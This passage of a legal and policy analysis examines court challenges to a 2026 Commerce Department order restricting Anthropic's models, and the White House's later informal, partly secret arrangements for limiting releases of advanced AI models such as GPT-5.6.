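| TikTok app store ban, 2020 | Same day as Commerce's rule | Granted 9 days after filing | None |
| Pentagon dispute, San Francisco | 10 days | Granted 17 days after filing | Trial court, 171 days after filing |
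| Pentagon dispute, D.C. Circuit | 10 days | Refused 30 days after filing | 200 days after filing |
| June order | 11 days | None | None |

The order ended seven days after Legion filed. If Legion's case had moved as fast as the TikTok case, which a judge in the same Washington court decided, the ruling would have come on July 2, a day after Fable 5 became available again. At Judge Lin's pace, it would have come on July 10.

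Anthropic could have sued sooner, but would not have gained much. If it had gone to court on the evening of June 12 and a judge had taken 17 days, as Lin did, the injunction would have come on June 29. Lin also delayed her March injunction by seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Clearinghouse. A similar delay would have run until July 6, almost a week after the order ended.

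Some of this delay comes from the parties and the court's rules. Anthropic took ten days to sue the Pentagon, even though it had seen the dispute coming for months, and filed its first motion with six sworn statements and 27 exhibits. Legion took eleven days. In the Washington court, the government normally gets seven days to oppose a request for a preliminary injunction. A challenger that shows why it needs a quick hearing can usually get one within 21 days. That is fast for litigation, but three days longer than the June order lasted.

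### An emergency restraining order

A temporary restraining order is the fastest remedy a court has. A judge can grant one within hours, in extreme cases before the other side has replied. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period, so one granted on June 13 could have covered the entire time the June order was in effect.

Judges have acted quickly against security measures before. President Trump signed his first travel ban on January 27, 2017, and the next evening Judge Ann Donnelly in Brooklyn stopped officials from deporting travellers who had landed with valid visas. These travellers had already been through the government's checks, and letting them stay for a few weeks carried little obvious risk.

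A judge asked on June 13 to put Fable 5 back online would have faced a much harder choice, and she would probably have refused to suspend the whole order. She would have known that the model had a working bypass, that officials considered it a threat, and that Anthropic had no fix yet. She would also have had to find that the challenger was likely to win, which is difficult under ultra vires review. In 1952 Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused the steel companies a restraining order the day after the seizure, although they later won their case.

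A narrower request would have had a better chance. Anthropic could have asked only for protection from penalties if some customers who swore they were American turned out to be lying. On paper, the government would have given up very little, since Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using either model. Officials could still have objected that a foreign intelligence officer would lie about being American. But the judge could have limited the protection to established business customers, who are easier to check. Most US hospitals, banks and law firms might then have kept access to Fable 5 while the dispute over foreign users continued.

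Even a refusal could have been useful, because government lawyers would have had to come to court within a day or two and describe the danger, in the judge's chambers if necessary. Anthropic said the letter it received contained no details of the concern, so a hearing would have given it a chance to find out what it was supposed to fix.

None of this would have helped Legion much. Its Canadian developers were the people the order restricted, and because Legion didn't sue until the eleventh day, it would have had difficulty arguing that it needed a ruling by that evening.

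### After the order is withdrawn

Federal courts decide only live disputes. Once a plaintiff has everything it asked for, the case is usually moot and the judge dismisses it. Legion wanted the order to end, and it ended on June 30. But mootness has two exceptions, and at least one of them might have allowed the case to continue.

The exception for *voluntary cessation* keeps a defendant from stopping its conduct to get the case dismissed and then starting again. Courts make the defendant show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur.

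The Supreme Court applied this rule to a national security case in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents told him during a trip to Sudan that he was on the No Fly List. He said they offered to take him off it if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused, and sued in 2013. In 2016 the government removed him from the list without explanation and asked the judge to dismiss the case. An official swore that the government would not put him back on the list "based on the currently available information".

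The justices unanimously held that this was not enough. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that the official had not ruled out relisting Fikre if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. He also wrote that the government must meet the same "formidable" standard as a private defendant. Justice Alito wrote in a separate opinion that officials do not necessarily have to reveal classified information to meet it.

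Lutnick offered less reassurance than the official in *Fikre*, because he expressly reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Neither he nor Kessler has said that Commerce lacks authority over hosted access or will stop claiming that authority. If Legion had continued, a judge applying *Fikre* would probably have refused to dismiss the case as moot.

The government would have had one serious argument, that a judge would need to assess any later order on its own facts. Anthropic had changed the safeguards, so such an order would respond to a new model, a new bypass or a broken promise. This argument is fairly strong against complaints that Lutnick had too little evidence in June, but weak against the claim that answering a prompt isn't an export, because that question would be the same for any jailbreak.

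A better-drafted order, with a fixed end date, might have been harder to challenge. When a restriction expires on a preset date, the government can say the lawsuit did not cause it to end, so the voluntary cessation exception to mootness may not apply. In October 2017 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an earlier version of the travel ban as moot because the relevant provision had expired "by its own terms". Critics of the June order want Congress to put time limits on such orders, but they would also need to seek a fast route to court.

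The second exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The action must be too short for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same plaintiff must have a reasonable expectation of facing it again. *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) appears to help Legion on the first requirement, because the Supreme Court held that two years was too short in a dispute over government contracts. But judges consider how long actions of that *kind* usually last, and the government could argue that Lutnick's letter merely happened to be brief. The letter had no end date, and Commerce has left similar letters to chipmakers in force for much longer than 18 days.

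A customer may be better placed than a developer to show that the dispute could recur. In a comment to Bloomberg quoted by Gizmodo, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked who was to say that officials couldn't do the same "against another company, like OpenAI". An order against OpenAI would harm Legion, though not Anthropic, if Legion had switched to OpenAI's models by then. A company that always wants the most capable model is likely to be using whichever one worries officials next.

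Legion therefore had a decent argument that its case could go on, but little reason to pay for it, since it had its model back and could not recover damages. Even if it had won a preliminary injunction, it might not have been able to recover its legal fees. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that drivers who won a preliminary injunction before the state repealed the law they were challenging had not "prevailed" and could not claim their fees. That case concerned a civil rights statute, but the main statute on legal fees in suits against the federal government also requires the plaintiff to have prevailed.

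Legion gave up an advantage by dropping the case, because in a lawsuit already under way the government has to prove that it won't repeat what it did. Anyone who sues today, with no order in force, has to prove that a new one is imminent, and a sentence in a withdrawal letter reserving the right to act is weak evidence of that. Courts probably won't decide whether export law covers hosted access until Commerce restricts another model and the order lasts long enough for someone to challenge it.

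### Relief for one customer or for all of them

Suppose Legion had won while the order was still in force. Until recently, a judge might have blocked the order for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about the President's attempt to limit birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal judges probably lack the power to issue these universal injunctions. A judge may give each plaintiff "complete relief", but should not go further to protect people who haven't sued.

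Sometimes a judge can't help the plaintiff without helping others. Justice Barrett gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music at night. If one household wins an order to turn it down, the other neighbours benefit too. Legion's lawyers could have argued that Fable 5 was like this, because Anthropic had turned it off for everyone. But Anthropic can switch access on for particular accounts, and it did so for Mythos 5 after June 26, when Lutnick exempted a list of organisations. A judge could have given Legion complete relief by ordering Commerce to treat it as though it were on such a list, and the engineer in Toronto would have had to bring her own case.

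If Anthropic had sued and won, every customer would have benefited, because complete relief for the provider means it can serve any customer without penalty. After *CASA*, the scope of the remedy depends heavily on who is willing to sue, and Anthropic stayed out of Legion's case. When asked about it, the company told The Next Web that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter.

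Customers have two other routes to a broad remedy. One is a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. This can be fast. Less than two weeks after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally approved a class of children affected by the citizenship order and blocked the order for all of them. Anthropic's foreign customers might be harder to group, because a hospital in Ottawa and an anonymous account in Moscow raise different risks.

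The other is *vacatur*, in which the judge cancels the agency's action instead of forbidding officials to enforce it against someone. Legion asked for this. Barrett left open whether the APA allows vacatur, and lower courts still use it. According to Clearinghouse, in August 2026 Lin vacated the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's boycott and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out the President's order. But ECRA exempts export controls from APA review, so Legion would have had trouble getting the same remedy. It could still have hoped for a written opinion that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and other customers could have cited that opinion in their own suits within days.

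### When the provider stays cautious

Legion sued the government, so an injunction would have barred officials from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion. It would not have required Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic would have decided whether to rely on it.

The main legal risk is that an appeals court might reverse the injunction and Commerce might then try to penalise the provider for what it supplied in the meantime. Two justices disagreed about whether officials may do this in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. Relying on the injunction would give the provider a strong defence to a criminal charge but a weaker one to civil penalties, so it would have to hope for leniency or ask the judge to expressly forbid later penalties.

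Large companies take such risks seriously. After President Trump suspended enforcement of the TikTok law in January 2025, Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February 13, when they had the Attorney General's written assurance. A trial judge's preliminary order, with an appeal pending, offers less reassurance than a promise from the President, who controls the prosecutors.

Anthropic also had reasons to be careful. If a judge had ruled for Legion in the last week of June, Anthropic might have restored Fable 5 at once, because it thought the danger was exaggerated. But it might also have waited a few days to finish its new classifier and its talks with Commerce, which would have left Legion's developers without the model for that time.

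## Restrictions agreed without a formal order

Since June 2026, officials have mostly limited new models by asking developers to cooperate. The White House has asked one developer to hold back a model, drawn up a review procedure that it won't publish, and collected promises from six companies. No second order like Lutnick's has become public. If this continues, companies and officials may settle the practical limits between themselves, and courts may never have to decide what export law allows.

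| Step | What the public can see | What binds the companies | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | The full text, but not the classified thresholds | Nothing, because it instructs agencies | Very little, because it gives nobody enforceable rights |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI's announcement and press reports of the request | No known legal duty | A claim that officials coerced OpenAI |
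| Review framework, July 31 | Its title, date and length, and details from unnamed sources | Nothing, if it is as voluntary as officials say | Whether agencies may keep it secret |
| White House accord, September 29 | The main commitments | Nothing directly | Possibly a company's failure to keep a public promise |
| Deadlines under the accord, reported December 3 | The dates | Nothing directly | The same |

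### The June 2 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary access framework. The head of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

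Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early and that the government helps to choose. A developer that follows every step therefore gives officials access first, then the partners, then everyone else. Press accounts usually count the 30 days back from public release instead. An earlier plan had a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

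Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer does not limit the authority agencies have under other laws, so Lutnick did not contradict it by relying on export law. Even if he had, Anthropic could not have sued to enforce it, because Trump included the usual clause under which the order creates no enforceable rights.

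Lawyers soon questioned how voluntary the scheme was. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but pointed to the amount of government machinery behind it. After the June order, HSF Kramer warned that the threat of sudden export controls made staying out risky for developers.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the White House's National Cyber Director's office and its science and technology office asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about the request on June 24, twelve days after Anthropic's models went offline.

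Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said only that their participation "has been shared with the government". In a memo to employees quoted by Quartz (2026), Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which would mean OpenAI needed officials' permission and was not just telling them who its customers were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) supports the memo's version and adds that OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not such severe restrictions. About 20 companies got the model, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name them.

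OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, after 13 days. That month, Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model.

Nobody has published a written order to OpenAI, or reported a deadline or a penalty, so a court would have had trouble finding anything to set aside. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can generally review only final agency action, which has to settle someone's rights or carry legal consequences, and OpenAI had no known legal duty to agree.

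### A framework of seven pages

On August 3, a White House official announced that the review framework was complete but would not release it. The official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

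People briefed on that meeting outlined the framework to Axios. It covers closed models, not open ones, with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". During the review, a developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. Limiting that access could be expensive for a company whose engineers rely on its newest model. Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which would at least avoid interrupting earlier work.

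Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the text on August 7 and sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. In Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), its lawyers said they wanted only the procedure, the participants and the legal basis, not the classified thresholds. "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify," they wrote. Arthur Rothrock, the chief executive of Legion, submitted a supporting declaration, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

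The government's first release was 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement in September. On October 30 it withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and supplied an index describing them.

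Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the contents of the index of withheld records, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages to AI labs naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said those names came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director. The first message is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release, and the last is dated September 17. So Altman's phrase "customer by customer" was probably accurate, and officials kept clearing customers well after GPT-5.6.

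The only record the government pointed to for the legal basis was a draft executive order from May 24. Protect Democracy says the administration set up the process without any legal authority. That criticism is too broad if the framework really is voluntary, because officials would need a statute to penalise a company for refusing a request, but not to make one.

Some of the government's reasons for secrecy look open to challenge. It cited an exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified records, yet in August the White House official had referred to the framework as unclassified. Officials can classify a document later, within limits. The government also cited an exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice. Courts don't let agencies use the deliberations part to hide rules they actually apply, and officials had already shown this text to companies. The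 government could answer that a voluntary framework isn't a rule, or that the exemption also protects communications with the President. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide, though judges usually accept officials' classification decisions.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these exemptions by early November. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the judge will have decided that the public may read the framework without deciding whether the government may use it.

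### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed what the White House calls an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized part of the accord as "police yourselves". Trump described the agreement as morally binding, according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

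Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord does not restrict access to any model, but it could make restrictions easier to arrange, because a critical audit would give officials a reason to ask for a delay and make it harder for the company to justify refusing. A company that misses the deadline breaks no known law. If it falsely told customers that it had kept its promises, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception, but the commission would have to choose to bring a case.

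Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Companies would then have duties to meet, but also a published rule they could challenge in court.

### Why a company goes along

A company may comply because it agrees, since developers of models that are good at hacking have their own reasons to limit access at first. OpenAI wrote that it chose a phased release for GPT-5.6 partly because no test could capture every way people might misuse the model. Anthropic had already limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April.

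AI companies also want to release their products quickly. Altman told staff that doing what the government asked was the best way to get GPT-5.6 widely released as soon as possible, a source told The Information. He was probably right. The restriction lasted 13 days, less time than Judge Lin took to rule on Anthropic's request for an injunction in March. If it had sued, OpenAI would also have had to explain to a judge, in a public filing, why officials were wrong to worry about its product.

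Developers face more lasting pressure because they need other things from the government. A developer may want to sell to federal agencies, and it may need export licences for chips it uses abroad or for foreign engineers who handle controlled technology. Even without a threat, executives can see that officials have discretion over much of this, and that a company that wins a lawsuit over one model will be dealing with the government over another within months.

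OpenAI could also look at Anthropic, which by late June had spent more than three months in court and was still shut out of Pentagon work. The final ruling did not come until August, when Lin called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "illegal and baseless," as quoted in FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

HSF Kramer concludes from the June order that negotiating may bring faster and better results than suing. The conclusion rests on one episode, in which Anthropic negotiated, so nobody knows how a lawsuit would have ended. But most companies would probably negotiate too.

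These private agreements still depend on legal questions that courts have left open. A developer that thinks Commerce can lawfully cut off its foreign customers' access overnight will accept a fairly demanding request. If a court ruled that export law doesn't cover hosted models, the same developer could bargain much harder. For now, a cautious company has to behave as if the power exists, so officials get much of the benefit of a broad reading of export law without having to defend that reading in court.

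### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may try to persuade a company, even forcefully, but the First Amendment forbids them to use threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban. The main case on this, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned the distribution of paperbacks in Rhode Island.

The state had set up a commission to protect young people from corrupting books. It sent notices to Max Silverstein, a wholesale distributor, listing titles it considered objectionable. The commission had no power to ban a book, but it thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer later called to ask what he had done in response. Silverstein stopped selling the listed books and returned his unsold copies.

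In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that it had only given advice. Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. He treated the notices as a system of prior restraint with no judge supervising it. He also let the publishers sue, although the notices had gone to Silverstein, because a distributor with many other titles to sell had little reason to fight. But he allowed for officials who genuinely consult a business to help it obey a valid law.

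In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, told executives at Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed, holding that officials "cannot attempt to coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views". They considered four factors that lower courts had used: the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. In 2025 an appeals court nonetheless held that Vullo was immune from damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

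*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard it is for anyone except the company to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing. Justice Barrett wanted proof that a particular official had pressured a particular platform before it restricted a particular plaintiff, but the platforms had been removing such posts for their own reasons. She also rejected a claim based on the users' interest in reading other people's posts, calling it "startlingly broad".

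### Did officials coerce OpenAI?

The known facts about wording favour the government. OpenAI described what it received as a request, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No one has reported that an official mentioned export controls or any penalty to OpenAI.

Whether the two White House offices have power over developers is a closer question. Neither can license or ban a model. But the Rhode Island commission couldn't prosecute anyone either, and its notices worked because officials who could prosecute backed it. In June 2026, Commerce had just shown what it was prepared to do to a developer, and an executive reading a White House request that week would probably have thought of Lutnick's letter.

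OpenAI's real view is hard to judge from its public statements, because a company that needs officials to clear its next customer is unlikely to accuse them of threatening it. Still, it objected fairly bluntly in public, writing that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", and it had been previewing the model to officials for about a month. It seems to have cooperated more out of reluctance than fear.

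On the public evidence, a coercion claim would probably fail. A challenger would need more than timing to link the request to OpenAI with the action against Anthropic, such as an email warning OpenAI that it could expect a similar letter if it refused. If timing were enough, officials could hardly speak to a company for weeks after acting against a competitor. The withheld messages might contain such a warning, though the index describes them only as lists of cleared partners. Later requests are a little more vulnerable to challenge, because a lawyer could argue that Kessler's July remark about the bureau's "tools" publicly warned companies what would happen if they refused.

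A challenger who proved a threat might still lose. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* concern speech, so the challenger would first have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is at least partly speech. Officials would answer that they were worried about hacking and had no interest in suppressing any opinion. The government could also rely on Brennan's allowance for genuine consultation, but he had in mind help with obeying a valid law, and no court has said that export law applies to a model like GPT-5.6.

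OpenAI would have been the natural plaintiff, but it did not want to sue. A business left off the list would have had somewhat better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. But OpenAI also had its own reasons for limiting the release at first, and a customer would need to show that it would have been given access without the government's request. The best plaintiff would be a company that OpenAI proposed and officials refused. That company might never learn of the refusal, because the government is withholding the messages.

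### Faster safeguards or secret rules?

Supporters of this approach can point to how little disruption it caused. OpenAI held back a model that no one was using yet, for 13 days, while about 20 organisations tested it, whereas Anthropic's customers lost a model they had already built into their work. Officials and engineers can also adjust a private arrangement as models change, without waiting for Congress or a rulemaking. The engineers know things about the models that few legislators do.

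There is a good argument for keeping part of the process secret. If developers knew the exact test score that made a model "covered", they could train their models to score just below it. A published list of partners might tell foreign intelligence services which American companies had the newest defensive tools and which did not.

Neither reason explains why the procedure has to be secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Developers couldn't game the process just by knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes and how to object. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for mistakes that outsiders could have caught.

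The best-supported complaint is unequal treatment. Three large labs commented on the draft, while companies that weren't invited to the August meeting did not learn what was in the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed that these companies could face a complicated choice about opting in to a framework they hadn't read. Critics cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Many smaller developers have no model advanced enough for review, so the rules may not affect them yet, but the choice of trusted partners also affects ordinary businesses. A security firm that gets a new model weeks before its competitors has an advantage, and the competitors don't know why officials passed them over.

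Customers affected by an informal restriction have nobody to appeal to. OpenAI's customers probably had no contractual right to GPT-5.6 on any given day, and the government published no decision about them. The June order did far more damage, but it gave Legion a signed letter with a legal basis that its lawyers could challenge. Officials could reduce this problem by putting each request in writing and publishing it after the model is released, with customers' names removed. This would not delay any safeguards, and it would let a court see whether anyone had made a threat.
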